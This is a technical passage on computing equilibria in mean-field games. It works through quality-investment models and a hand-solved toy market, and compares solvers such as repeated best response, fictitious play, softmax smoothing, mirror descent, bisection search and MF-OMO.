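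The term $-cz$ affects welfare. An improvement that raises one firm's profit by 0.31 per date lowers its rivals' combined profit by 0.21, so the industry gains only 0.10. A planner who counted this loss would stop investing once quality reached 0.11, whereas firms that consider only their own profits continue until it reaches 0.71.

Another problem is that the formula Subramanian and Mahajan print omits the current quality, so investing leads to a quality of $\omega(1-x)$ or $\tfrac12\omega(1-x)$, contrary to the description in their text. Under the printed rule, when the average is above 0.4, a firm with quality 0.8 that invests ends up between 0 and 0.1, and only firms with quality below about 0.17 would risk investing. It is unclear from their text which rule they simulated, and therefore which game their learning runs solved. Most of those runs ended in one of two clusters.

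Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, use a version with one product and whole-number qualities from 0 to 9. It adds the improvement to the current quality, as the description requires:

$$x'=x+\lfloor\omega(10-x)\rfloor\quad\text{or}\quad x'=x+\lfloor\tfrac12\omega(10-x)\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The halved form again applies when the average is at or above $q$, which is 4 in the main environment and 5 in a changed one. Quality still doesn't depreciate. The rounding has a side effect: with the halved form, a firm at 8 can never improve, because the most it can gain rounds down to zero.

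Firms start evenly spread over the ten levels, with an average of 4.5. In the main environment, this average is above $q$, so rivals again don't matter. In the changed environment, the average starts below 5 but passes it after firms invest once, so rivals matter only on the first date.

Chen and colleagues also divide a firm's own quality by 10 in the reward but leave the average undivided:

$$r(x,a,\mu)=0.3\,\frac{x}{10}-0.2\,z-0.2\,a .$$

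At the starting average of 4.5, a typical firm earns 0.135 per date from its own quality and loses 0.9 from everyone else's. This mismatch does not change selfish behaviour, but it makes quality harmful to the group. If every firm moves up one level, each gains 0.03 and loses 0.2, so the best common policy is never to invest. Over the 50 dates, with a discount factor of 0.99, that policy gives −30.2 per firm. Yet Chen and colleagues report a lower value, −35.1, for the cooperative optimum they use to judge methods for inferring rewards from behaviour. Either the game they simulated differs from the printed one, or their benchmark is not the optimum.

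### A version in which rivals do discourage investment

The average has a real role in a variant by Cui and Koeppl, in *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021), which descends from the same model. Quality again runs from 0 to 9 and the reward is

$$r(x,a,\mu)=\frac{0.3\,x}{1+z}-2a .$$

Here the average divides the firm's own quality instead of adding a separate loss. One more level of quality earns the firm an extra 0.3 per date when rivals' products are worthless, but only 0.05 when the average is 5. An investment raises quality by one level with probability $(9-x)/10$, whatever the rivals do, so the average now affects incentives only through the reward, not the dynamics.

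In Cui and Koeppl's game, each firm responds to a weighted total of the qualities of the products it competes with. A function called a graphon specifies how strongly any two firms in an infinitely large network compete. All firms start at quality 0 and play for 50 dates without discounting. Cui and Koeppl find that each firm invests up to a certain quality and then stops. Firms with more connections stop at a lower quality because they compete with more products.

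In a market where all firms compete equally, suppose a firm has reached quality 3 with 45 dates left to benefit from an improvement. If the average quality is also 3, the next level is worth $45\times0.3/4=3.4$. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, so its expected benefit is just over its cost of 2. With 44 dates left, the expected benefit is just under 2. Most firms therefore stop at 3, and a few stop at 4. A firm with no competing products would continue to 7 or 8.

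*Graphon Mean Field Games with a Representative Player* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game as a test case. It proves that network games of this kind have a unique equilibrium under conditions like those in the earlier uniqueness proof, with a network version of the Lasry–Lions condition. If all firms compete equally, the investment game satisfies the ordinary condition in its weak form, because $0.3/(1+z)$ falls as $z$ rises. The path of average quality is therefore the same in every equilibrium, even if firms are sometimes indifferent between actions.

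This game has no depreciation either. It avoids the multiple equilibria of Subramanian and Mahajan's game because it has a fixed start and a last date, but it cannot represent a mature industry in which firms invest just to keep up.

### A market solved by hand

In a toy market with two quality levels, rivals discourage investment and products depreciate. (All numbers for this example are calculated.) A product has low quality, $x=0$, or high quality, $x=1$, and $m$ is the share of firms with high quality. A high-quality firm earns $1/(1+m)$ per date and a low-quality firm earns nothing. A low-quality firm can pay $\lambda=1.5$ for a 50% chance of high quality at the next date. A high-quality product becomes low-quality with probability 0.1 per date, and the discount factor is 0.9.

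If nobody invested, the share of high-quality firms would fall to zero. A single high-quality firm would then earn 1 per date, so investing would be worthwhile. If every low-quality firm invested, the share would rise to 5/6, and profits would be too low to justify the cost. So in equilibrium some low-quality firms invest and others don't, which requires them to be indifferent between the two. A program that keeps switching to the best response would cycle instead of reaching this equilibrium.

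A firm that never invests and has low quality is worth zero, so indifference means $V(0)=0$. The investment must then exactly pay for itself:

$$1.5=0.9\times0.5\times V(1),\qquad\text{so } V(1)=3.33 .$$

Bellman's equation for a high-quality firm is

$$V(1)=\frac{1}{1+m}+0.9\times0.9\times V(1),$$

because the firm keeps its quality with probability 0.9 and is worth nothing if it loses it. This gives a profit of $0.19\times3.33=0.633$ per date, so $m=0.579$. Finally, the number of products that become high-quality must equal the number that depreciate. If each low-quality firm invests with probability $p$, then $0.5\,p\,(1-m)=0.1\,m$, and $p=0.275$.

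No other equilibrium exists, because profits fall as $m$ rises. If $m$ were higher, no firm would invest and $m$ would fall, while if $m$ were lower, every low-quality firm would invest and $m$ would rise. The market also fits the economic interpretation of Light and Weintraub's theorem, since a high-quality firm is more likely than a low-quality one to have high quality at the next date, and stronger competition makes a low-quality firm less willing to invest.

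The equilibrium responds to the cost of investment as follows:

| Investment cost $\lambda$ | Share of high-quality firms | Chance that a low-quality firm invests | Profit of a high-quality firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 27.5% | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 18% | 4.5% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | – |

When investing costs 1.5 or 2.0, a low-quality firm is worth nothing, even though a successful investment leads to a profitable product, because competition from other firms that invest removes the whole gain. At a cost of 1.0, low-quality firms have a positive value because all of them invest, which leaves no further firms to compete the gain away.

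Firms in this market invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. When one more firm improves its product, it earns $1/(1+m)$ but reduces the profits of the others. The industry's total profit per date is $m/(1+m)$, which rises with $m$ at a rate of only $1/(1+m)^2$. A cartel would weigh that smaller gain against the cost of investment and keep only 26% of products at high quality, compared with 58% in the equilibrium. If it took over the market at the equilibrium, it would stop investing for several dates, let quality decline, and raise the industry's discounted profit from 1.93 to 2.25 per firm. The model includes only profits, and customers might well prefer the equilibrium.

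Without depreciation, the toy market would have the same defect as Subramanian and Mahajan's game. A high-quality firm would keep its profit forever, so with an investment cost of 3, low-quality firms would stop investing once half the market had high quality. Every share of high-quality firms from 50% to 100% would then be a stationary equilibrium.

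## When does repeated best response settle at an equilibrium?

The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to guess a population distribution, find the best response to it, compute the distribution that this response produces, and repeat with that distribution as the new guess. This works when an error in the guess leads to a smaller error in the resulting distribution. In many games it leads to a larger one, and the guesses then swing around the equilibrium without reaching it, even if there is only one.

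### The basic algorithm

For a stationary equilibrium, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a starting distribution $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Hold the current distribution $\mu^{(j)}$ fixed and solve the single-agent problem with Bellman's equation. The result is a best response.
3. Let everyone follow that policy and compute the distribution it induces, $\mu^{(j+1)}$.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy's exploitability is small enough.

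The same loop finds time-varying equilibria, using the backward and forward calculations described earlier for steps 2 and 3. In both cases, each round applies the fixed-point map once: $\mu^{(j+1)}=\Gamma(\mu^{(j)})$. The rounds are stages of a calculation, not points in time, so a cycle in them does not imply that real people would cycle.

A simple condition guarantees success. Measure the distance between two distributions by the share of people who would have to change state to turn one into the other, $d(\mu,\mu')=\tfrac12\sum_x|\mu(x)-\mu'(x)|$. The map is a contraction if some number $L<1$ satisfies

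$$d\big(\Gamma(\mu),\Gamma(\mu')\big)\le L\,d(\mu,\mu')\qquad\text{for every pair } \mu,\mu'.$$

Applying this to two successive guesses shows that each step is at most $L$ times as long as the one before. After $j$ rounds the step has shrunk to at most $L^j$ times the first step, and all the steps still to come add up to at most

$$\frac{L^j}{1-L}\,d\big(\mu^{(1)},\mu^{(0)}\big).$$

This total goes to zero, so the guesses approach a limit. The map is continuous, so this limit is a fixed point and therefore an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, because the map would have to bring any two closer together while leaving both where they are.

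Cui and Koeppl split $L$ into two factors, $L_1$ and $L_2$. A change in the distribution changes the best response by at most $L_1$ times as much, and a change in policy changes the induced distribution by at most $L_2$ times as much. Repeated best response converges to an equilibrium if $L_1L_2<1$. When this condition fails, the cause is usually $L_1$.

### One game, different outcomes

In the malware model, an agent needs to know only the average infection $z$, so the whole algorithm reduces to a rule that turns one number into another. For a given $z$, the agent's indifference condition determines the threshold $\theta$, and the formula for $z(\theta)$ gives the infection that results. The table shows the first rounds for $k=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$. (All numbers for the malware model and the toy market are calculations from the models' formulas.)

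| Repair cost $\lambda$ | Starting guess | Next four guesses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.298, 0.371, 0.336, 0.351 | settles at 0.346 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | cycles for ever |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1, 0.251, 0.441, 0.331 | settles at 0.363 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 0.369, 1, 0.369 | cycles for ever |

In the first row, the guesses converge to the equilibrium that Huang and Ma found. They alternate between sides of it because a healthier forecast makes agents wait longer, which produces more infection. Near the equilibrium, the error changes sign each round and shrinks to about 45% of its previous size. The same 45% explains why agents' reactions cancel 31% of the direct effect of a change in the repair cost, leaving $1/1.45$, or 69%. The contraction argument applies here because the map sends the range from 0.298 to 0.5 into itself and its slope there is never steeper than −0.59.

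With the same costs but a starting guess of zero, the program never gets close to the equilibrium. By the two inequalities for the repair cost, at a cost of 0.5 nobody ever repairs if the forecast is below about 0.11, and everybody repairs at every date if it is above about 0.91. With a forecast of zero, all machines therefore deteriorate until average infection is 1. With a forecast of 1, everybody repairs and infection disappears, which returns the forecast to zero. Any starting guess outside the two limits ends in this cycle, and any guess between them leads to the equilibrium.

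The cycle depends on the jump in the map where the threshold reaches zero. Huang and Ma's continuity condition rules out this jump, but the example does not meet the condition because its cost of 0.5 is below the required 0.54. At a cost of 0.55 the condition holds, and the program settles even when it starts from zero.

Their condition makes the map continuous but doesn't make it a contraction. At a repair cost of 1.2, the map is continuous and has a single equilibrium, with an average infection of 0.59, yet the guesses alternate between 0.37 and 1. The slope at that equilibrium is −1.44, so each round turns a small error into a larger one on the other side of the equilibrium. The slope becomes steeper than −1 once the cost exceeds about 1.01. Any decreasing map has at most one fixed point, however steep it is, so a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a program will find it.

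### Why games with finitely many states never contract

Unlike in the malware model, repeated best response never settles from any ordinary starting guess in the toy market with two quality levels. With an investment cost of 1.5, all low-quality firms invest if the forecast share $m$ of high-quality firms is below its equilibrium value of 0.579, and none invest if it is above. The guesses therefore alternate between 0.833 and zero from the first round on.

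Even a starting guess of exactly 0.579 does not help, because firms are then indifferent and the program has to pick an action for them. If it makes them all invest, the next guess is 0.833, and if it splits them evenly, it is 0.714. The equilibrium requires 27.5% of them to invest, but the single-agent problem does not determine that share.

Cui and Koeppl prove that this difficulty is general. In games with finitely many states, actions and dates, if the program chooses its best responses from a finite list of policies, the fixed-point map is either constant or not a contraction. The list could contain every deterministic policy, and it could also include policies that split evenly between equally good actions.

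1. A finite list of policies produces only finitely many distributions. If the map is not constant, at least two of them differ, and some smallest distance $\delta>0$ separates any two different ones.
2. Take two forecasts that lead to different distributions, draw a straight line between them, and mark $N$ equal steps along it.
3. The output changes somewhere on the line, so it changes within one of the steps. There it jumps by at least $\delta$, while the forecast moves by at most $1/N$.
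4. As $N$ grows, the ratio of the jump to the step exceeds any fixed number, so no $L$ can bound it.

In the toy market, the smallest distance is 0.833. The theorem does not apply to the original malware model, because infection is continuous and the threshold can shift by any small amount. It does apply to versions with ten infection levels, because they have only eleven threshold policies.

The theorem does not establish whether the algorithm converges. If an investment costs 1.0 in the toy market, low-quality firms invest regardless of the forecast, so the map is constant and one round is enough. On the beach with two bars, a program that starts with everyone at the left bar keeps them there, and this distribution is an equilibrium. Repeated best response can work when agents strictly prefer what they do at the equilibrium. It may fail when the equilibrium requires agents to be indifferent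 and to split in the right proportions, which is typical when they avoid crowds or free-ride.

### Taking smaller steps

Damping is the simplest cure. The program moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the old distribution to the new one:

$$\mu^{(j+1)}=(1-\eta)\,\mu^{(j)}+\eta\,\Gamma\big(\mu^{(j)}\big).$$

If the map has slope $-s$ at the equilibrium, the damped version has slope $1-\eta(1+s)$, so errors near the equilibrium shrink whenever $\eta<2/(1+s)$. In the malware model with a repair cost of 1.2, $s=1.44$, so errors shrink for any $\eta$ below 0.82. Half steps ($\eta=0.5$) also end the cycle at a repair cost of 0.5. Starting from zero, the next guesses are 0.50, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.35.

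Damping can make the iteration converge even when the map narrowly fails to be a contraction. In *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria...*, Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025) study finite-horizon games whose rewards include a smoothing term, like the entropy bonus described below. They calculate a bound on the factor by which one round can multiply an error. If the bound is exactly 1, plain iteration might cycle without converging, but they prove that the damped version converges for every fixed $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

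A fixed step is not enough for convergence where the map jumps. In the toy market, the damped guesses soon stay between $0.579(1-\eta)$ and $0.579+0.254\eta$ (0.52 and 0.60 for $\eta=0.1$), but keep oscillating within that band. A smaller step narrows the band but slows the approach, which suggests starting with large steps and shrinking them.

The policy needs averaging too. Even when the damped distribution is almost exactly right, the best response to it still has either all low-quality firms investing or none, so a program that returned its latest best response would give a highly exploitable policy.

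### Fictitious play

Fictitious play handles both problems. In each round the agent best-responds to the average of all earlier distributions, so the step size in round $j$ is $1/j$. Write $\mu^{(i)}$ for the distribution that the best response $\pi^{(i)}$ induces. Perrin and colleagues average the distributions and policies at each date $n$ as follows:

$$\bar\mu^{(j)}_n=\frac{j-1}{j}\,\bar\mu^{(j-1)}_n+\frac1j\,\mu^{(j)}_n,\qquad
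\bar\pi^{(j)}_n(a|x)=\frac{\sum_{i\le j}\mu^{(i)}_n(x)\,\pi^{(i)}_n(a|x)}{\sum_{i\le j}\mu^{(i)}_n(x)} .$$

The second formula weights each past policy by how many agents were in state $x$ when they used it. Applying the same idea to the stationary toy market shows why the weights matter. With a starting guess of zero, the average share of high-quality firms is 0.833 after one round, 0.417 after two and 0.583 after ten. From the hundredth round on, it stays within 0.006 of the equilibrium.

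By then, the best response has been "invest" in about 69% of rounds. An unweighted average would therefore make a low-quality firm invest 69% of the time, far more than the 27.5% it needs. But in the rounds when everyone invests, only a sixth of firms have low quality, while in the other rounds all of them do. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.69\times\frac16}{0.69\times\frac16+0.31}\approx 0.27,$$

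which is the equilibrium probability up to rounding.

Perrin and colleagues prove a speed for monotone games, the ones that meet the Lasry–Lions condition. They treat rounds as a continuous variable $t$, so that the average moves according to $\dot{\bar\mu}=(\nu-\bar\mu)/t$, where $\nu$ is the distribution that the current best response induces. The exploitability $\mathcal E$ of the average policy then satisfies

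$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}\le-\frac{\mathcal E}{t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathcal E(t)\le\frac{\mathcal E(1)}{t}.$$

Two effects produce the inequality. First, the average policy moves towards the best response, which on its own closes the gap between them at the rate $\mathcal E/t$. Second, the crowd moves, which changes the reward $g(x,\bar\mu)$ in each state. Write $\dot g(x)$ for that change. The best responder collects it according to $\nu$ and the average agent according to $\bar\mu$, so the gap also changes by

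$$\sum_x\dot g(x)\big(\nu(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)=t\sum_x\dot g(x)\,\dot{\bar\mu}(x).$$

In a monotone game, states that gain people do not, on balance, become more rewarding, so this sum is never positive and the second effect can only help. The derivation requires that rewards are smooth and that the population does not affect transitions, as in the uniqueness proof for crowd-averse games.

A real program runs in separate rounds, and Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a rate for that case, $1/\sqrt t$. In their experiments, exploitability fell at close to $1/t$ when the program computed each round exactly. They tested the beach with 100 positions and a game in which agents want to stay near the average position. The theorem doesn't cover the second game, because its rewards favour crowding and the average position also affects how agents move, so the method can work in cases where it has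 no guarantee.

The $1/t$ result also extends to games with shocks that hit everyone. Each agent's policy must then depend on the whole history of shocks, so the calculation grows quickly. A shock with two possible values has more than a thousand possible histories after ten dates.

Fictitious play can fail outside monotone games. Cui and Koeppl tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which beating an opponent earns twice as much as losing to one costs, with higher stakes for paper and higher still for scissors. This game breaks the Lasry–Lions condition because moving people from scissors to rock makes rock more attractive relative to scissors. Fictitious play that averaged both policies and distributions did not settle at the equilibrium, but a variant that averaged only the policies found it exactly. Neither variant solved their 50-date epidemic game, in which the population affects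 transitions. Unlike the formula above, their algorithm gives every past policy equal weight in every state, so the epidemic result is weaker evidence against the method of Perrin and colleagues.

### Softmax policies

The other cure is to remove the jump itself. Suppose agents choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. A small change in the forecast then changes the policy by a small amount. With a temperature $\tau$ and a reference policy $q$, also called the prior, the softmax policy is

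$$\pi(a|x)=\frac{q(a|x)\,e^{Q(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b}q(b|x)\,e^{Q(x,b)/\tau}},$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and behaving well afterwards. A high temperature keeps the policy close to $q$, and a low one brings it close to a best response.

There are two ways to calculate $Q$. One uses the ordinary Bellman equation and applies the softmax at the end, giving what Cui and Koeppl call a Boltzmann policy. The other, entropy regularization, adds $-\tau\ln\pi(a|x)$ to the agent's reward, a bonus for choosing unlikely actions. The softmax policy with a uniform $q$ is then exactly optimal. With either method, the smoothed game has an equilibrium at every temperature.

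Cui and Koeppl prove that the smoothed map is a contraction if

$$\tau>\frac{|A|\,(|A|-1)}{2}\,K_QK_\Psi\,\frac{q_{\max}^2}{q_{\min}^2}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $K_Q$ bounds how sensitive action values are to the distribution, $K_\Psi$ bounds how sensitive the distribution is to the policy, and $q_{\max}$ and $q_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference policy. The bound must also exceed a small positive minimum when the agent receives the entropy bonus. They also prove that the smoothed equilibria become as good as exact ones as the temperature goes to zero. The guarantee of settling requires a high enough temperature, while the guarantee of accuracy requires a low one, and no theorem shows that a single temperature can satisfy both.

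The toy market shows the conflict. Only low-quality firms have a choice, so the policy is a single probability $p$. If investing is worth $\Delta$ more than not investing, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}},\qquad m=\frac{5p}{1+5p},$$

where the second formula balances the firms that gain high quality against those that lose it. With the entropy bonus and a temperature of 0.5, the guesses start at 0 and go to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.60 before settling at 0.597. The exact equilibrium is 0.579. At a temperature of 0.05 the smoothed equilibrium is closer, at 0.586, but the program can't reach it and swings between 0.07 and 0.83. The change from swinging to settling comes at a temperature of about 0.1.

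The bias at a temperature of 0.5 is small partly by luck, because only low-quality firms have a choice and so only they earn the entropy bonus. This makes high quality less attractive and offsets some of the extra investment. If the program uses ordinary values without the bonus, it settles at 0.69 at the same temperature. Then 45% of low-quality firms invest at each date, and a single firm could gain 0.14 over its lifetime by deviating, compared with 0.02 with the bonus.

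### Moving the reference policy

Cui and Koeppl first tried their methods on a game in which each player chooses left or right once and is penalized in proportion to the share of players who chose the same side, at twice the rate on the right. At the equilibrium, two thirds go left. Their bound guarantees convergence at temperatures above 1, and in practice the program converged at about 0.7 and above. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives 57% on the left, well short of two thirds.

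Cui and Koeppl reduce this bias with prior descent, which uses the smoothed equilibrium as the reference policy for the next run. In the left–right game at a temperature of 1, successive runs give 57%, 61% and 63% (again calculated from the formula). If a run returns the policy it started from, $q$ cancels out of the softmax formula and both directions must be equally good, which happens only at two thirds. The repeated runs therefore approach the exact equilibrium even though the temperature stays at 1. Cui and Koeppl report that prior descent also found the exact equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

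In the epidemic game, exact best responses ended in a cycle. Softmax policies settled when the temperature was above a critical value, but more slowly as it got closer to that value. With a uniform reference policy, the lowest exploitability was about 0.281. Prior descent cut this to about 0.068, but only when the program raised the temperature after each run. With a fixed temperature, later runs could get worse. Prior descent also takes a lot of computation because it repeats the entire iteration many times.

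Smoothing helps little when random actions work very badly. Cui and Koeppl simulated taxis that choose between two regions of a small map and can block one another, a game with about 130 million states. Taxis that acted at random did so badly that no temperature they tried made the program settle while keeping the drivers competent. The fleet kept switching from one region to the other, much like the crowd in the left–right game.

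### How strong are the newer guarantees?

Recent work looks for contraction conditions that are easier to meet in games with a smoothing term. Aydın and colleagues express theirs through two numbers. $B$ measures how strongly the crowd at one date changes behaviour through its effect on values, and it shrinks as the smoothing gets stronger. $A$ measures how strongly an error in one date's distribution carries over to the next. For a stationary equilibrium, earlier work required

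$$A+\frac{B}{1-\gamma}<1,$$

whereas for a game with a last date, however distant, it is enough that

$$\gamma\big(\sqrt{A+B}+\sqrt{B}\big)^2<1 .$$

In the example of Aydın and colleagues, $\gamma=0.9833$, $A=0.6$ and $B=0.01$. The left side of the stationary condition is 1.199, so that condition fails, but the left side of the finite-horizon condition is 0.76, so that one holds. The improvement comes from giving each date its own weight when measuring distance. An error at one date passes forward through the population and backward through agents' expectations, and the weights make these two effects magnify each other less. Under further conditions, equilibria of longer and longer games approach a stationary one, so a program can solve a long finite game when the stationary iteration is not guaranteed to converge.

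These conditions are still hard to meet. $A$ is at least $\tfrac32K$, and $K/2$ is at least the difference between the next-state probabilities of two agents who take the same action in different states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the finite-horizon condition therefore holds only if this difference is at most 0.37. In the toy market, a firm that doesn't invest has high quality at the next date with probability 0.9 if it has high quality now, and with probability 0 otherwise. The difference is 0.9, so the condition fails at every temperature, even though the program settles at a temperature of 0.5. Most models of capital, reputation or chronic illness have states that persist in this way.

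The conditions get harder to check when several populations interact, such as buyers and sellers. In principle, checking them requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each population at each date after the first, which is 147 rows for three populations and 50 dates. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...*, reduce this to minimising or maximising over a single variable. They also show that updating some populations more often than others does not relax the condition if the analysis uses only bounds on how sensitive rewards and transitions are.

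Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026), in *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, study games with several populations, where each population prepares for the worst path that the others could take within some distance of the forecast. The best-response map is again generally not a contraction, but an entropy bonus makes it one if the temperature exceeds a sum, over all dates, of how sensitive a population's reward is to its own distribution. This threshold applies when a population guards against every path the others could possibly take, and narrower ranges need a higher temperature. Because the sum runs over all dates, a game that lasts twice as long can need twice the temperature.

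In one experiment by Jeloka and colleagues, three populations chase one another on a five-by-five grid. Repeated best response needed an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1 to settle. At that temperature, the cautious population's reward fell by 2.0 on average in the worst tenth of simulated deviations by the others, compared with 1.1 for the cautious policy that fictitious play found without an entropy bonus. The randomness that made the iteration stable had undone the protection that caution was meant to provide. Fictitious play was slower but steady, and they prove that its exploitability falls as $1/t$ when each population guards against every possible path. The proof requires crowd aversion only within each population, and the rewards may depend on the other populations in any bounded way.

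## Which other solvers are there, and which equilibrium do they find?

Repeated best response fully solves the agent's decision problem in every round, even though the population will have changed by the next. Other solvers improve the policy gradually, search over forecasts of the population, or turn the equilibrium conditions into a quantity to minimise. They work in more games than repeated best response, but if a game has several equilibria, the choice of solver and starting point can determine which one you find.

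### Policy iteration and mirror descent

Policy iteration replaces the best response with a single policy improvement step. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following the current policy, while the population keeps its current distribution. Each round has three steps.

1. Compute $Q$ for the current policy and the distribution it induces.
2. In every state, switch to the action with the highest $Q$.
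3. Compute the distribution that the new policy induces.

In a single-agent problem, no round can make the policy worse, so the method ends at an optimum. Guo and Laurière (2026) point out in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* that this argument fails in a mean-field game, because step 3 changes the problem that step 2 was solving.

The toy market with two quality levels shows the failure. (All figures for this market are again calculations, with an investment cost of 1.5.) If low-quality firms invest with probability $p$, investing now is worth more than not investing by

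$$\Delta(p)=\frac{0.45\,R-0.285}{0.19+0.45\,p},\qquad R=\frac{1+5p}{1+10p},$$

where $R$ is the profit of a high-quality firm. If they all invest, $\Delta=-0.06$ and policy iteration makes them all stop. If none invest, $\Delta=0.87$ and they all start again.

Two common methods smooth this. Smooth policy iteration damps the distribution, and Boltzmann policy iteration replaces step 2 with a softmax over the latest $Q$. The softmax stops the cycle but leaves a bias. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy market settles with 47% of low-quality firms investing, compared with 27.5% at the equilibrium.

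Online mirror descent removes the bias by applying the softmax to the sum of all past action values:

$$\pi_{j+1}(a|x)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i\le j}Q_i(x,a)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i\le j}Q_i(x,b)\big)},$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size. As long as one action has a higher value than another, the sum keeps shifting probability towards it. The policy can therefore settle on a mixture only if the actions in it are equally good. In the toy market with $\eta=10$, the share of low-quality firms that invest goes from 50% to 37%, 29%, 27.6% and 27.5%. If $\eta$ is above about 20, errors near the equilibrium grow instead.

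Mirror descent multiplies rewards by the step size, so a game with rewards ten times as large needs steps a tenth of the size. Guo and Laurière simulated a crowd in a concert room of 15 by 15 cells, where people move towards two attractions and dislike crowding. After 1,000 rounds, mirror descent with a step of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability of all the methods they tried, 0.0077 without random movement and 0.00075 with it. When they made the crowding penalty ten times as large, the same step left a highly exploitable policy. A step of 0.01 brought exploitability down to 0.66 and 0.48, but a form of fictitious play did better, with 0.53 and 0.17.

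Theory is little help in choosing the step size. According to Guo and Laurière, convergence proofs for monotone games treat the round number as a continuous variable, so a program with discrete rounds needs its own analysis.

### Searching over the forecast

When agents respond to the population only through one number, the search for an equilibrium can be much simpler. Let $F(m)$ be the value that number takes if everyone expects $m$ and behaves accordingly, so that an equilibrium is a point where $F(m)=m$. Repeated best response jumps from $m$ all the way to $F(m)$, which may be far on the other side of the equilibrium. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026) uses only the sign of the error $F(m)-m$.

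1. Start with an interval that contains every possible value of $m$.
2. Take the midpoint as the forecast, solve the agent's problem and compute $F(m)$.
3. If $F(m)$ is below $m$, the forecast was too high, so keep the lower half of the interval. If it is above $m$, keep the upper half.
4. Repeat until $m$ and $F(m)$ are close enough.

At the bottom of the interval, $F(m)$ is at least $m$, and at the top it is at most $m$. Every halving preserves this, so if $F$ is continuous, the remaining interval always contains an equilibrium. The method doesn't require $F$ to be a contraction, the game to be monotone, or the equilibrium to be unique. Light does assume that each forecast leads to exactly one long-run distribution. He adds an entropy bonus to keep $F$ continuous when there are finitely many actions.

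Repeated softmax responses never settle in the toy market at a temperature of 0.05, but the halving search finds the smoothed equilibrium to three decimals in seven tries: 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.563, 0.594, 0.578 and 0.586. Light proves that with temperature $\tau$ and $|A|$ actions, nobody can gain more than $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from a smoothed equilibrium. That bound is 0.35 here, and the exploitability is 0.008. The search needs little computation, so it is practical to compare many policies. In a model of retailers on an online marketplace, Light computed equilibria for 65 combinations of storage charges and commissions, typically with 10 to 15 halvings each.

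When a forecast has two or more numbers, there is no longer a single direction in which to correct an error. Light instead divides the space of forecasts into small triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and estimates $F$ at the corners. Interpolating between the corners gives a continuous function, which must have a fixed point in at least one triangle. The program finds such a triangle, improves the estimates at its corners and searches again. If the range of each number is split into 20 intervals, the grid has 21 points for one number, 9,261 for three and about 86 million for six. The beach with seven spots would need six numbers, since the seven shares add up to 1.

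### Turning equilibrium into minimisation

Another approach writes the equilibrium as one optimisation problem over state–action frequencies. Let $d_n(x,a)$ be the share of the population that is in state $x$ and takes action $a$ at date $n$. These numbers contain both the distribution and the policy. Add a guess $V_n(x)$ for the value of each state, and define the loss from an action as

$$s_n(x,a)=V_n(x)-r(x,a,\mu_n)-\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a,\mu_n)\,V_{n+1}(x').$$

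An equilibrium of a game with a last date has to meet three requirements. The frequencies at each date must follow from those at the date before, no loss may be negative, and nobody may use an action with a positive loss. Mean-field occupation measure optimization, or MF-OMO, treats $d$, $V$ and $s$ as separate variables, keeps $d$ and $s$ from going negative, and minimises

$$\text{(errors in the flow of people)}^2+\text{(errors in the definition of } s)^2+\sum_{n,x,a}d_n(x,a)\,s_n(x,a).$$

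The minimum is zero exactly when the game has an equilibrium, and every point that attains zero is one.

In the two-date infection game, everyone starts infected and 30% protect themselves at the equilibrium. If half protect themselves instead, half are infected at the second date, so each person who protects gives up 0.4 in reward to avoid an expected loss of 0.3, a net loss of 0.1. Half the population does this, so the last sum is 0.05. The exploitability is also 0.05, and the two are always equal if $d$ comes from an actual policy and $V$ holds the optimal values.

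A program can minimise the objective by gradient descent, moving any values that violate the constraints back to the nearest allowed ones after each step. Guo and Laurière prove that for smooth rewards and transitions, this converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. But the objective is not convex, so a program that starts elsewhere can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

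MF-OMO was also tested on Cui and Koeppl's 50-date epidemic game. With similar running times for every method, only MF-OMO with the Adam optimiser, a common variant of gradient descent, cut exploitability below 1% of its starting value. With 100 dates, two other versions of MF-OMO also did so, but mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent did not.

If rewards are linear in the distribution and the population does not affect transitions, the formulation can in principle also list every equilibrium. For each date, state and action, either nobody uses the action or its loss is zero, and choosing one of these two conditions in every case leaves a linear problem. But with seven spots, three actions and ten dates, there are $2^{210}$ combinations of choices, or about $10^{63}$.

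A solver can also minimize exploitability directly. In *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022) keep a small library of policies and find the mixture of them that no policy in the library can exploit. They then compute the best response to that mixture among all policies and add it to the library. If the best response is already in the library, the mixture is an equilibrium. The process must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, but even the seven-spot beach with three actions has 2,187 of them. Finding the mixture would be routine in a two-player game, but here the reward need not be linear in the mixture, so they use a general-purpose search.

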